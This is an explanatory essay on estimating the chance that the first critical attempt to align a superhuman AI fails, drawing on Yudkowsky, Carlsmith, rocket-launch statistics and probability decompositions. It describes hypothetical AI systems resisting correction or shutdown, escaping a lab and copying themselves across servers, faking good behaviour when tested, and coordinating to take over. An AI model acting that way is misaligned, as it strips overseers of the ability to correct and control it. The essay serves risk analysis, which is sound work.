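# Estimating the probability that the first attempt to align a superhuman AI fails

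## What exactly is being estimated

AI alignment is the problem of building an AI system that tries to do what the people responsible for it intend. Alignment concerns the AI's motives, and Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) distinguishes it from both knowledge and morality, so an aligned AI can still be too stupid to do its job. Joseph Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) illustrates the difference between incompetence and misalignment with an AI that trades on the stock market. If the AI tries to make money but loses it by misjudging a share price, it is incompetent. If it competently pursues something its designers never wanted, it is misaligned. The closest human comparison to misalignment is an employee who steals from the firm, rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

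"Superhuman AI" has no agreed meaning. Carlsmith's threshold is a system that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, political or military strategy, engineering and persuasion, and that also makes plans and understands how gaining power would affect them. Other writers mean superintelligence (ASI), an AI far better than people at almost everything. Whether a failure could be final depends on whether an AI, or several acting together, could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. A position that would let them do so is usually called a decisive strategic advantage.

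Unlike most dangerous technology, an AI with the wrong goals might actively try to spread and to stop people from correcting it. Carlsmith points out that the contamination from a melted reactor does neither. An AI that can plan has a reason to stay switched on, keep its goals unchanged and acquire resources, because these help with nearly any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. If an AI with the wrong goals held a decisive strategic advantage and used it, nobody could correct the mistake and try again.

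The first critical attempt is the first time people build or deploy AI that could permanently overpower humanity if it tried. The failure rate, written *p*, is the probability that one critical attempt produces AI misaligned badly enough to take over if it can. These definitions leave unclear when the attempt takes place and which AI is being judged.

### One final test

The best-known statement of the idea is "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also publishes an edited version. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The list's third point is that alignment has to work on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure at that level kills everybody. Yudkowsky's examples of dangerous systems include an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and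 build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks, and an AI that can manipulate people like machinery if it has any two-way channel to them.

He thinks researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, and that with unlimited retries they would eventually find out for themselves which ideas work. He considers the problem lethal because they have to get it right before anyone has seen a real superintelligence fail.

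Readers took this in very different ways, and in May 2026 Yudkowsky published a longer defence, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which he builds on three historical failures. In 1982 engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its ageing battery. They had planned to fix faults remotely, but this update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander never received a fix or any other update.

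His next case is the Mars Observer, which lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve and collected in the lines during the eleven-month flight. NASA understood the physics thoroughly and had earlier probes to learn from, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of weightlessness. The third case is the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France began building in 1929, based on the lessons of the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes, a gap that French commanders had considered and judged safe enough. France could not extend the line and fight the campaign again.

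The most common objection to Yudkowsky's view is that developers will have any number of tries with weaker AI. He replies that many small tries can still leave only one at the larger task, and gives the example of French soldiers, who had many separate engagements with German ones. A shoe company can likewise try many designs but usually gets one chance to survive as a company. Weaker AI can teach people a good deal, but the experiments that everyone is sure to survive are on AI that could not have taken over, and an AI that reasons correctly will know this. He compares relying on these experiments to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion. However long the run of good results, somebody eventually has to rely on an AI that could take over, and no earlier experiment will have tested quite that.

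Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of training AI from human feedback, had earlier accused Yudkowsky of switching between this claim and a much stronger one, that experiments before the critical attempt teach nothing about alignment. Commenters on the 2026 post debated the accusation at length. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the question had always been whether people would learn *enough*. Several critics accepted that a critical attempt is coming and said that the disagreement is about how much people will learn before it, for which the post offers analogies but no measurements. That seems right. How much carries over from weaker systems is a separate part of the estimate, and the existence of a critical attempt does not settle it.

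Having only one try does not determine *p*, the probability that it fails. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the example of sipping from a new bottle of water. The sip is a critical try with respect to whether the bottle contains poison, and the drinker would learn nothing from a failure, but nobody minds because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which people managed by practising in lower-stakes settings that were close enough to the real one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about the Maginot Line, noting that Germany also had only one shot at that campaign and its plan worked.

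It helps to consider "critical" and "first" separately, as a commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did in the same discussion. A try is *critical* if its failure would be unacceptable, and *first* to the degree that it differs from everything tried before. Sending astronauts to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have flown safely is critical but hardly first. Whether a try is critical can depend on details, as in another commenter's puzzle about an asteroid on course for Earth. If there is time to watch one deflection mission fail and then launch a second, neither mission is critical. A shield close to the Earth is critical because nobody can test it until the asteroid arrives. A high failure rate requires a hard task and a try that is both critical and very different from earlier ones.

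### Which event is the attempt?

Carlsmith objects to the phrase mainly because it could refer to several different events. He sorts these events by who would hold the decisive strategic advantage and by how much the AIs would have to coordinate.

| Kind of advantage | When it exists | What it takes to end in doom |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from any other | That agent tries |
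| Coordination | A set of AI agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate | All of them try, and they coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose power if a set of agents all grabbed for it within a short period, even with no plan between them | All of them do so within that period |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a long period | All of them do so within the longer period, and people fail to correct the early cases in time |

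With a unilateral advantage, the attempt is building or deploying the first agent that could win alone. Yudkowsky's list describes this case, and it is what "first attempt" most naturally suggests. But it can be unclear how many agents there are. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as a single agent if they share a lineage and work towards the same outcome in the world, so a company running a million copies may be testing only one agent, but it is testing a million if each copy cares about its own fate.

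The ability to take over is also a matter of degree, since any attempt has some chance of success. Successive systems may each be more likely to succeed than the last, with no clear day on which an AI gains the ability. An estimator therefore has to choose a threshold, and a 50% chance of success will be reached by a different system than near-certainty. Developers may pass either threshold without noticing. Carlsmith adds that people should try to prevent any one agent from ever gaining this ability, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to it.

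Keeping the world strong will probably mean using other AIs. Defending against a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender, and overseeing an assistant whose work no human can follow may require an equally capable overseer. Agent A then has no unilateral advantage, because agents B, C and D hold it in check, but all four together may have a coordination advantage. In this case, the attempt comes when the AIs that people rely on to restrain one another could win by joining forces. Carlsmith thinks some set of AIs is likely to reach this position eventually if development continues unabated, and that this is harder to prevent than the unilateral case. The attempt fails only if every AI whose help is needed to win defects. This may be safer than relying on a single agent, unless the AIs share the same flaw. People could also keep the AIs from communicating unobserved, and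 then bad motives alone would not be enough to cause failure.

In the two correlation cases, no single moment counts as the attempt. Carlsmith imagines that Agent A escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across server farms in one country, and that Agent B later does the same elsewhere without having heard of A. If this happens often enough and people fail to contain it, humans end up disempowered even though the AIs never cooperated and might even be fighting each other. The length of the period affects how likely this is. If every AI had to act at the same instant, failure would require an extremely unlikely coincidence. Over a somewhat longer period, a war or a natural disaster could give many AIs the same incentive at once, or one visible rebellion could prompt the rest to join. Over a long period, the AIs' actions could be more spread out and still disempower humans, but people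 would have time to deal with A before B began. "The attempt" here is the whole period in which humanity could not recover from a correlated failure, and *p* is the probability that a severe enough series of failures occurs during it.

This list is incomplete. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that humans could lose meaningful control before any AI had a decisive advantage, because advances in capability may favour arrangements in which people have less say. Carlsmith himself adds that when a developer deploys an AI based on a claim that it is too weak to do serious harm, the deployment is a critical try with respect to that claim. If the claim is wrong, the developer will have made the first critical try without intending to.

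### Handing safety research to AIs

Three more candidates come from a plan that is already under way. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, described on the Dwarkesh Podcast how AIs that match top human AI researchers could start a feedback loop, with each generation helping to build a smarter one. Human safety researchers might not keep up, so many in the field hope to hand the safety work to AIs too. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats this as an especially important use of AI labour and examines how it could fail. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already tried AI agents as alignment researchers on ten known kinds of alignment failure. For deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced human researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

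A commenter in the 2026 discussion, who places most of their hope in this route, observed that three things could be called the first critical try under it.

One of them is the handover as a whole, an extended project that can go wrong in two ways. The AIs may seize power along the way, or they may do the safety work badly, even without bad motives. Carlsmith warned in a 2021 report that people might build well-behaved systems, ask them for a plan, and find that the systems had no adequate plan either. By the strict definition of *p*, nothing has failed at that point, because no existing AI would take over, and the failure comes only with the next generation of AIs.

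Another candidate is the first point at which AIs could take over if all of them conspired. This is close to Carlsmith's coordination advantage, and it could arrive early in the handover, or before it, with AIs that are only modestly better than people. The last candidate is the superintelligence that the trusted AIs eventually build. Humans would hardly be making the attempt to align it themselves. They would influence it through the AIs they had chosen to trust and whatever those AIs had worked out.

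The commenter thought that most of the problem was handing over to AIs that will really do a good job while avoiding an earlier takeover. A reader of Yudkowsky who pictures a vastly superior mind is considering a different event. A forecaster could consistently give a 10 per cent chance of failure at the first point where a conspiracy could succeed and a 50 per cent chance for the later superintelligence, and either figure could appear in print as the chance that the first attempt fails. These events may also happen in sequence, so that surviving one only leads to the next.

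### From some misalignment to doom

Even with the event fixed, four different outcomes tend to go by the name of failure.

The mildest is *some misalignment*. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs a power grid for two towns and, because its objectives are faulty, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People could be badly hurt, but the AI is not trying to gain or keep power, and the whole future is not at stake. A forecaster can be nearly certain that the first critical attempt will produce some misalignment and still think *p* is small.

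*Catastrophic misalignment* means that the AI would take over if it could. This is what the failure rate measures.

*Takeover* means that an AI tries to take over and succeeds. If the AI has a decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense, success follows from trying, so the chance of takeover is close to the chance of catastrophic misalignment. Takeover becomes less likely than catastrophic misalignment when the advantage is partial or depends on several AIs acting together. Carlsmith's report separates the attempt from its success, with one step for misaligned power-seeking that does more than a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and another for the growth of that damage into the disempowerment of humanity. He thinks it somewhat more likely than not that humanity would avoid disempowerment even after suffering that much damage.

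*Doom* is human extinction or permanent loss of control caused by misaligned AI. A takeover that people reverse does not count. Writers draw this line in different places. Carlsmith also asks whether disempowerment would ruin the long-term value of the future, and answers that it very probably would. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky sets a far lower bar and counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. Taken literally, a world in which a few thousand people live on under the permanent rule of an AI would meet his standard for success, even though it is doom as defined here. He is therefore predicting a narrower event than many other people are, so his pessimism is more extreme than a comparison of percentages alone would suggest.

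The probability of doom also depends on whether anyone makes the attempt and under what conditions. The commenter from the AI Futures Project put the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if companies race ahead with their current plans, but gave a lower figure for doom because governments might first agree on rules that change those conditions. The two figures would seem contradictory to a reader who didn't know that they estimate different things.

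### What the numbers mean

A probability in this field is a degree of belief, because there is no record of past critical attempts from which to count failures. It partly reflects ignorance about facts that skill cannot change. Carlsmith gives the example of AIs that fake good behaviour to gain power later. Training may not produce such AIs by default, in which case even developers who don't know how to prevent the problem would avoid it. A *p* of 10 per cent therefore does not mean that one in ten competent teams would fail.

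A *conditional* probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody makes a critical attempt by a certain date, and a 20 per cent chance that the attempt fails if somebody makes it. The failure rate *p* is the conditional probability, 20 per cent. The chance that a failed attempt occurs by that date is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent.

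The *odds* are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

odds = (1 − *p*) / *p*

If *p* is 20 per cent, the odds of success are 0.8 / 0.2, or four to one. Odds are convenient for describing the effect of extra effort or evidence, because one can multiply them. If better testing doubled the odds, they would become eight to one, and *p* would fall to one in nine, about 11 per cent. The same doubling reduces *p* much less in proportion when *p* starts high. If *p* started at 90 per cent, it would fall only to about 82 per cent.

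Carlsmith's 2021 report gives 40 per cent to its third premise, that building *practically* aligned AI will be "much harder" than building AI that is not practically aligned but still looks attractive enough to deploy. Practically aligned AI never seeks power in unintended ways in any situation it will in fact meet. The 40 per cent is the probability that this claim about difficulty is true, but it is especially easy to misread as a failure rate when quoted without its conditions.

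Carlsmith's premise is that an aligned system would be much harder to build than a misaligned one. A plane that flies safely in many conditions is likewise harder to build than one that merely flies, but people avoid most crashes because engineers do the extra work and passengers stay away from planes that have not had it. The premise could also be true without any disaster, if developers held back or learned from early accidents. It could be false and a careless company could still deploy a misaligned system. Carlsmith assigns probabilities of 65 and 40 per cent to the two further steps between the premise and the disempowerment of humanity. If the premise is true, he therefore puts the chance of disempowerment by this route at 26 per cent. Without assuming the premise, but granting that powerful planning AI is feasible and that people have strong incentives to build it, the chance is about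 10 per cent.

The 40 per cent depends on his assumptions. In a shorter version of the argument, which does not assume strong incentives, he gives nearly the same premise 35 per cent. All these figures cover every relevant system that anyone deploys before 2070, rather than a single attempt, so they are not directly comparable with Yudkowsky's view of the first critical try or the AI Futures Project commenter's 80 or 90 per cent.

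Published estimates of the chance that the first attempt fails range from about one per cent to above 95 per cent. They differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are estimating different events. To tell how much each reason contributes, one has to settle on a single event and then build the estimate from its parts.

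## Choosing a starting rate from other first attempts

The quickest way to get a first figure for *p* is to ignore the details of AI and ask how often comparable first attempts fail. Forecasters call this the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case, such as how developers train the AI, what they plan to do if it misbehaves and which steps look hard. People who rely on the inside view alone tend to be too optimistic about their own projects.

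Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, presented its first practical use, forecasting the cost of large transport projects. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, gathers enough reliable data to see how their results vary, and estimates where the new project falls among them. The forecaster does not try to predict the particular events that will affect the new project (*Survival of the Unfittest*, 2013). For the first critical attempt, a forecaster would choose a class of difficult undertakings, use the share that failed as a starting value for *p*, and then adjust it for what is different about AI.

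A forecast can draw on earlier projects that differ in their details, as long as they are statistically similar. An obvious objection to doing this for superhuman AI is that it is unlike anything else. Forecasters for a rail project made the same objection when asked to compare it with earlier ones. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) replies that every railway has its own site and design, yet railways as a group are very likely to go far over budget and attract far fewer passengers than planned. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) adds that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than other managers, and suggests that they think they have little to learn from other people's projects.

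This reply only partly works for AI. Researchers know that railways resemble one another in this way because they have data on many railways. Nobody has data showing that building a superhuman AI resembles launching a rocket, so the forecaster has to assume that it does.

### Rockets, Mars probes and small satellites

The first flights of new rockets are the best-documented first attempts. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* lists 40 rockets that first flew between 2010 and early 2025, of which 18 (45 per cent) failed on that flight. The failure rate was 27 per cent (7 of 26) on second flights and 6 per cent (1 of 18) on third flights. These figures overstate how much rockets improve, because some that fail early never fly again.

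People can disagree about what counts as failure even for a rocket launch. The German company Isar Aerospace launched its Spectrum rocket from Norway in March 2025. The rocket flew for about 30 seconds, fell into the sea and exploded. The company's chief executive called the flight "a great success", while Slingshot counts it as a failure.

The Space Review's *First flight facts* defines its terms more explicitly. It counts a rocket as new if its makers did not derive it directly from an existing one, even if the two share some parts. It counts as a failure anything from an explosion on the launch pad to a working satellite in a poor orbit. By these definitions, 14 of the 29 new rockets that first flew between January 1980 and March 2002 failed on that flight. That is 48 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent of all launches since 1980. Experienced companies failed on 33 per cent of their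 first flights and newcomers on 73 per cent, which works out to six of 18 and eight of 11.

Cross and Vesely (2018) found a much lower rate in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, written for rocket builders who wanted a realistic estimate for early flights. They considered only American rockets from developers with at least five successful launches, and they pooled first and second flights. They counted a flight as a failure if the mission was lost, whether or not the rocket survived. They found 15 failures in 151 flights, or 10 per cent. This is lower than the 33 per cent for experienced companies, probably mostly because Cross and Vesely also counted existing models as new if they had a significant change, such as a different upper stage or arrangement of boosters. For example, they counted nine versions of the Atlas 5 as separate new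 rockets.

Mars missions have a worse record. According to NASA's *25 Years of Continuous Robotic Mars Exploration*, only 12 of 26 attempts between 1960 and 1996 were even partly successful, a failure rate of 54 per cent. A count in The Space Review from the early 2000s lists 20 failures in 34 American and Russian missions. The Americans had lost 6 of 15, and the Soviet Union and Russia 14 of 19. Many of the early losses happened because the rocket failed, not the probe.

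Most of those missions were not first attempts. On their first attempts, the Soviet Union, the United States and Japan failed, while Europe, India and the United Arab Emirates put working orbiters around Mars, although the lander Europe sent with its orbiter never made contact. China's first probe never left Earth orbit because the Russian spacecraft carrying it broke down, but its first independent mission delivered an orbiter, a lander and a rover. That makes three or four failures in seven, depending on whether the probe on the Russian spacecraft counts as China's first attempt. The successful newcomers could study decades of other countries' losses, but if the first critical attempt to align a superhuman AI fails, there will be no later programme to study it.

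Small satellites are a third, rougher reference class. A former aerospace engineer, commenting on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, discussed cubesats, which university teams and small companies often assemble from ready-made parts. Until about 2009, roughly half of those launched never made contact or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20 per cent. The engineer thought it fell mostly because a few serious companies had begun launching many copies of one design, and because beginners could buy components that had already flown.

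Large construction projects are another candidate, but failure there usually means running late or over budget. A railway that costs twice what its planners promised still carries trains. Most large rail projects fail if an overrun counts as failure, but hardly any do if only a collapse counts.

### Famous failures and famous successes

Yudkowsky argues from individual cases instead of counts. He uses each of three historical failures to answer a particular reason for expecting a first attempt to go well.

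Yudkowsky uses Viking 1, which was lost to a software update, to answer people who expect to correct an AI's faults after deployment. He compares a channel for sending repairs to an aeroplane's wings, which hold up its weight without removing it. The probe was still out of reach, and no one could repair a fault in the repair mechanism itself. This is a fair warning about AI, since a misaligned system might well interfere with attempts to correct it. But an estimate of failure rates should count Viking 1 as a success, because the lander worked for six years, far longer than planned, and NASA counts the mission among its successes.

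The Mars Observer example is meant to show that thorough testing can miss a condition that occurs only in the real mission. Centrifuge and vacuum chamber tests would not have reproduced the slow leak that probably destroyed the probe. Everyone's statistics count this mission as a failure, unlike Viking 1.

The Maginot Line failed partly because of France's experience in the First World War. France built the forts its soldiers had wished for in that war. Its commanders calculated that a German force would need at least three days to cross the Ardennes, which would give them time to bring up troops, and they disregarded war games that suggested otherwise. Developers who have aligned many weaker systems could become confident in the same way. But Germany also had only one try, and it succeeded. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the chance of winning a war might be 50 per cent,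 because a country only has to make fewer mistakes than its enemy. That reasoning doesn't apply to a spacecraft, whose builders have no enemy to make mistakes.

The rehearsals for the moon landing, Carlsmith's example, came very close to the real thing. In May 1969, two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface and came back. Carlsmith says in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that whether AI allows rehearsals this good is a separate question. The moon landing is also a hand-picked case. The Soviet Union was building a moon rocket too, the N-1, which blew up on all four of its flights.

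People who think a first success is normal often cite bridges. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, a post on an AI safety forum, says that engineers with good enough blueprints do not have to build the same bridge a hundred times before it is safe. Likewise, before physicists set off a nuclear explosion, they worked out that it would not ignite the atmosphere. On this view, the first critical try is the last step of a long research programme, and most of the failures come earlier, on paper or in the laboratory. But the post concedes that nobody has such blueprints for AI yet, and the biggest danger it describes is that somebody will build the AI without them. One reply pointed to space probes that failed despite brilliant engineers and huge budgets. Another objection is that developers grow AI systems through training, so there is no blueprint to check. The example therefore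 supports a low failure rate mainly for developers who wait until they understand what they are building.

People usually call the steam engine an easy problem because inventors fixed its faults once they had seen them, but a problem that is easy in this sense can still have a high failure rate on the first attempt. Chris Olah, an AI researcher, put the steam engine near the easy end of a well-known chart of how difficult alignment might be. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, which pumps had never needed, and Cugnot allegedly drove it into a wall.

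Anecdotes can't settle the rate, because people remember some outcomes better than others. After SpaceX's first Falcon 1 rocket crashed in March 2006, many people remarked that most new rockets fail on their first flight. *Our rockets always blow up* (Day, 2006) checked the first orbital launch attempt of each family of rockets since Sputnik and found 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures, so slightly fewer than half failed. A response in The Space Review objected that Day had mixed rockets developed from scratch with rockets derived from older ones, which are easier to get right. Counting every case avoids the bias towards famous ones, but it still requires deciding which cases belong in the count.

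### How much the choice of class matters

An aircraft can be grouped with all aircraft, with others of its model or with the rest of its airline's fleet, and each group has a different crash rate. Statisticians call the problem of choosing between such groups the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. For a first critical attempt, the choice of class alone can move the starting rate from 3 to 74 per cent.

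| Class | Failures | Starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| All orbital launches, 2024 | 8 of 259 | 3% |
| First two flights of new or modified American rockets, experienced developers, 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 | 10% |
| First flights of entirely new rockets, experienced companies, 1980–2002 | 6 of 18 | 33% |
| American Mars missions to the early 2000s | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| First flights of new rockets, 2010–2025 | 18 of 40 | 45% |
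| All Mars missions, 1960–1996 | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| First flights of entirely new rockets, new companies, 1980–2002 | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Soviet and Russian Mars missions to the early 2000s | 14 of 19 | 74% |

The 3 per cent failure rate, from Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses*, is included for contrast, because nearly everything launched in a given year has flown before, while a first critical attempt is by definition new in some important way. The 10 per cent rate would suit a forecaster who thinks that the first AI able to take over will be a modified version of systems that developers already handle well. A forecaster who expects important differences from those systems should start between a third and three quarters.

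Narrowing the class until it closely resembles the case leaves few attempts to count. Seradata's *Analysis and Data*, an earlier count from the database that Slingshot now uses, found that half of all brand-new rockets since 1990 had failed on their first flight, but only 3 of the 10 since 2000. This suggested that new rockets were becoming more reliable, but the later count of 18 failures in 40 since 2010 gives little sign of that. In the Aerospace Corporation's class of 11 small rockets, four failed on their first flight, and one more failure would have raised the rate from 36 to 45 per cent.

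### Adjusting for what is different about AI

Several differences between AI and rockets suggest a higher failure rate for AI. For example, engineers understand the physics of a rocket far better than anyone understands the inside of a neural network, yet almost half of new rockets still fail on their first flight. Yudkowsky compares AI developers to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not have explained why. Developers do learn what a new model is like largely by training it and then examining it.

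The counts also leave out every project that engineers refused to begin. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to make a contagious virus that stops ageing. The engineer would refuse, because scientists have no good theory of how such a virus would work. Rockets fail often even though their builders start from designs that should work according to known science. If AI companies attempt projects that a cautious engineer would refuse, those projects should fail more often than the ones in the table.

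The developer's experience matters too. New rocket companies fail about twice as often as experienced ones. An AI company is hard to place in either group because it may have trained dozens of models but none that could take over. Competition could also leave it less time for testing than NASA had. Unlike a rocket, an AI may behave differently when it notices that it is being tested.

Other differences suggest a lower rate. *p* covers only misalignment bad enough for a takeover, while the rocket figures include satellites that reached the wrong orbit. In The Space Review's figures for all launches since 1980, about half of the failures still reached some orbit, so counting only the worst failures would give a lower rate.

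Rocket companies can also afford to lose a rocket. Spectrum carried no customer's satellite, and its upper stage had instruments to measure vibration and acceleration, so Isar could learn from the flight even though it failed. A company that could not survive one failure would presumably test for longer before launching. The rates in the table partly reflect how much risk people chose to take when they could try again, and a careful developer of superhuman AI might take less.

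Preparation can greatly reduce the chance that a first attempt fails. Cross and Vesely estimate a 13.4 per cent chance of failure for the first flight of an imaginary new rocket. If testing beforehand were worth as much as one successful flight, the chance would fall to 7 per cent, and if it were worth ten, to 1.3 per cent. In a more realistic example, where some of the engines and steering parts have already flown on other rockets but everything else is new, the chance falls only to 9 per cent. Cross and Vesely warn that new technology may fail in new ways that earlier flights would not have revealed. One of the main disagreements about *p* is how much credit to give tests on weaker AI.

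Finally, rockets are a good comparison only if alignment is hard in the way rocketry is hard. Day explains that rockets have very small margins, so losing one engine can be fatal, while an aeroplane that loses an engine can still glide to a landing. If training tends to produce well-behaved AI unless something unusual goes wrong, alignment is more like the aeroplane. Whether training does this is a question about AI, so counting rocket launches cannot answer it.

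The commenter from the AI Futures Project has used roughly this method. If the only difficulties were having a single critical try and people's usual optimism about their own projects, the commenter would expect failure about a third of the time, which happens to match the failure rate of experienced companies with entirely new rockets. Two such tries, if independent, would have a 56 per cent chance of at least one failure. The commenter's overall estimate of the chance of failure is 80 or 90 per cent, because it also allows for people's poor understanding of AI, the secrecy of AI companies and, above all, the race between them.

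A starting rate of one third is reasonable for a system that is new in important ways but comes from experienced developers. That makes the odds of success two to one. If the differences between AI and rockets halve those odds, *p* rises to 50 per cent. The same adjustment raises a starting rate of 10 per cent to 18 per cent, and one of 73 per cent to 84 per cent. To get from one third to the most pessimistic published figures, around 95 per cent, a forecaster would have to divide the odds of success by 38, and to get to 1 per cent they would have to multiply them by about 50. Nothing in the record of other first attempts justifies a change of either size, so a forecaster who gives either figure has to rely on arguments about AI itself.

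## Listing what must go right, or what must go wrong

Forecasters usually turn arguments about AI into a probability by dividing the problem into parts, estimating the probability of each part and multiplying the results. They can list everything that must go right for the first alignment attempt to succeed, or everything that must go wrong for it to end in disaster.

An outcome is conjunctive if every one of several conditions must hold, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. If success is conjunctive, failure is disjunctive, because a single missed requirement causes it. People can usually describe the same undertaking with either success or failure as the conjunctive outcome. They can say that a flight arrives safely only if the wings hold, the engines run and the pilot is competent, or that it crashes only if one engine fails, the other fails too and the pilot can't glide to a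 runway.

The choice of list matters because each added item lowers the product of the probabilities. If success has ten independent requirements and developers have a 90 per cent chance of meeting each one, their chance of success is only 35 per cent. At 95 per cent for each requirement it is 60 per cent, and they need 99 per cent for each to have a 90 per cent chance overall. If a disaster has five stages, a 90 per cent chance of each gives a 59 per cent chance of disaster, and an 80 per cent chance of each gives 33 per cent. A forecaster who thinks each item is likely can therefore conclude that disaster is unlikely if the list gives the stages of a disaster, or that failure is likely if it gives the requirements for success.

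| Chance of each item | All of 5 happen | All of 10 happen | All of 15 happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 86% |

### What must go right

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares 2022) lists fifteen requirements for humanity to survive the arrival of AGI. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that most possible outcomes are ruinous and few lead to survival. He wrote the list because people kept asking how he could be so sure of ruin, which they took to be a narrow range of outcomes.

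Four of his requirements concern the wider world. There must be some way of using an early, alignable AI to stop anyone else's AI from destroying the world. A leading developer must know of this plan and accept it. The developer must also have time to build, align and use AGI, which Soares thinks very likely requires being years ahead of everyone else or having only cautious and friendly rivals. Finally, no government can make a mistake that prevents the plan from working.

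Another five are technical. Alignment researchers must be central to how the developer builds and deploys the AI. They must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they must work on the problems productively. They must be able to reach a solution without a long series of steps, unless they have a lot of time. They must be able to do much of the work before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can avoid deploying a misaligned one until they finish.

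The remaining six concern the organisation that reaches superhuman AI first. Its teams must care about alignment in the right way, which for Soares rules out people who think raising an AI with kindness is enough. Its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, probably under great pressure and while experts disagree. Its staff must recognise warning signs. The team must not leak the technology or break up in a way that spreads it to other organisations, and it must keep its earlier insights secret to protect its lead.

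Soares puts the chance of survival below 10 per cent, but he doesn't give each requirement a probability or multiply the probabilities together. If the requirements were independent, an 86 per cent chance of meeting each would give a 10 per cent chance of survival. He calls the list a toy model and admits that multiplying would make survival look too unlikely. The requirements tend to be met or missed together, and some can stand in for others. For example, a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team or poor international coordination.

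The commenter titotal objected that Soares assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which needed about 72 hours of self-play to surpass what people had learned about Go in 2,500 years. This dispute affects the chance of doom but not *p*.

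Some of Soares's requirements have little to do with *p* either. A developer could align the first dangerous AI but have no plan for stopping somebody else from building a misaligned one. The first attempt would have succeeded, even if humanity did not survive the second. An estimate of *p* based on this list should include the technical requirements and most of the organisational ones, but not the plan for saving the world.

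Greg Colbourn (2023), in *P(doom|AGI) is high*, has a much shorter list of four unsolved problems: outer alignment (giving the AI the right objective), inner alignment (making sure the trained AI pursues that objective), misuse by people, and coordination in a world with several powerful AIs. He argues that any approach that looks promising for one or two of these leaves the others unsolved, and that a flaw in the solution to any of them could be fatal once AI is superhuman.

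A critic replied that Colbourn needs a separate argument for each problem, showing, for example, that failing at inner alignment would probably lead to doom even if people solved the other three. Colbourn answered that obviously nobody is close to solving any of the four, and that optimists have to deal with all of them. This doesn't answer the objection, because a problem that was unsolved in 2023 may be solved by the time somebody makes the critical attempt, and a partial solution might not be fatal. Misuse also belongs on a different list, because an AI that faithfully helps a murderer is not misaligned in the sense that *p* measures.

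### What must go wrong

Carlsmith's 2021 report contains the best-known list of steps to disaster. He gives 65 per cent to powerful planning AI becoming feasible by 2070 and 80 per cent to strong incentives to build it. He gives 40, 65 and 40 per cent to the next three steps, which run from the difficulty of alignment to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and 95 per cent to that disempowerment being an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

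*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity could survive, all of which must fail for doom to occur. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any AI with the wrong goals. The paper estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have failed, and calculates the resulting probability of doom for several imaginary forecasters.

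Only the possibility about the AI's goals corresponds to *p*, and even then only roughly, because it covers every such system over thousands of years. Setting it beside the chance of doom shows how far apart the two can be:

| Imaginary forecaster | Alignment fails, if powerful AI arrives | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 50% | 22% |
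| Cultural plateau fan | 80% | 48% |
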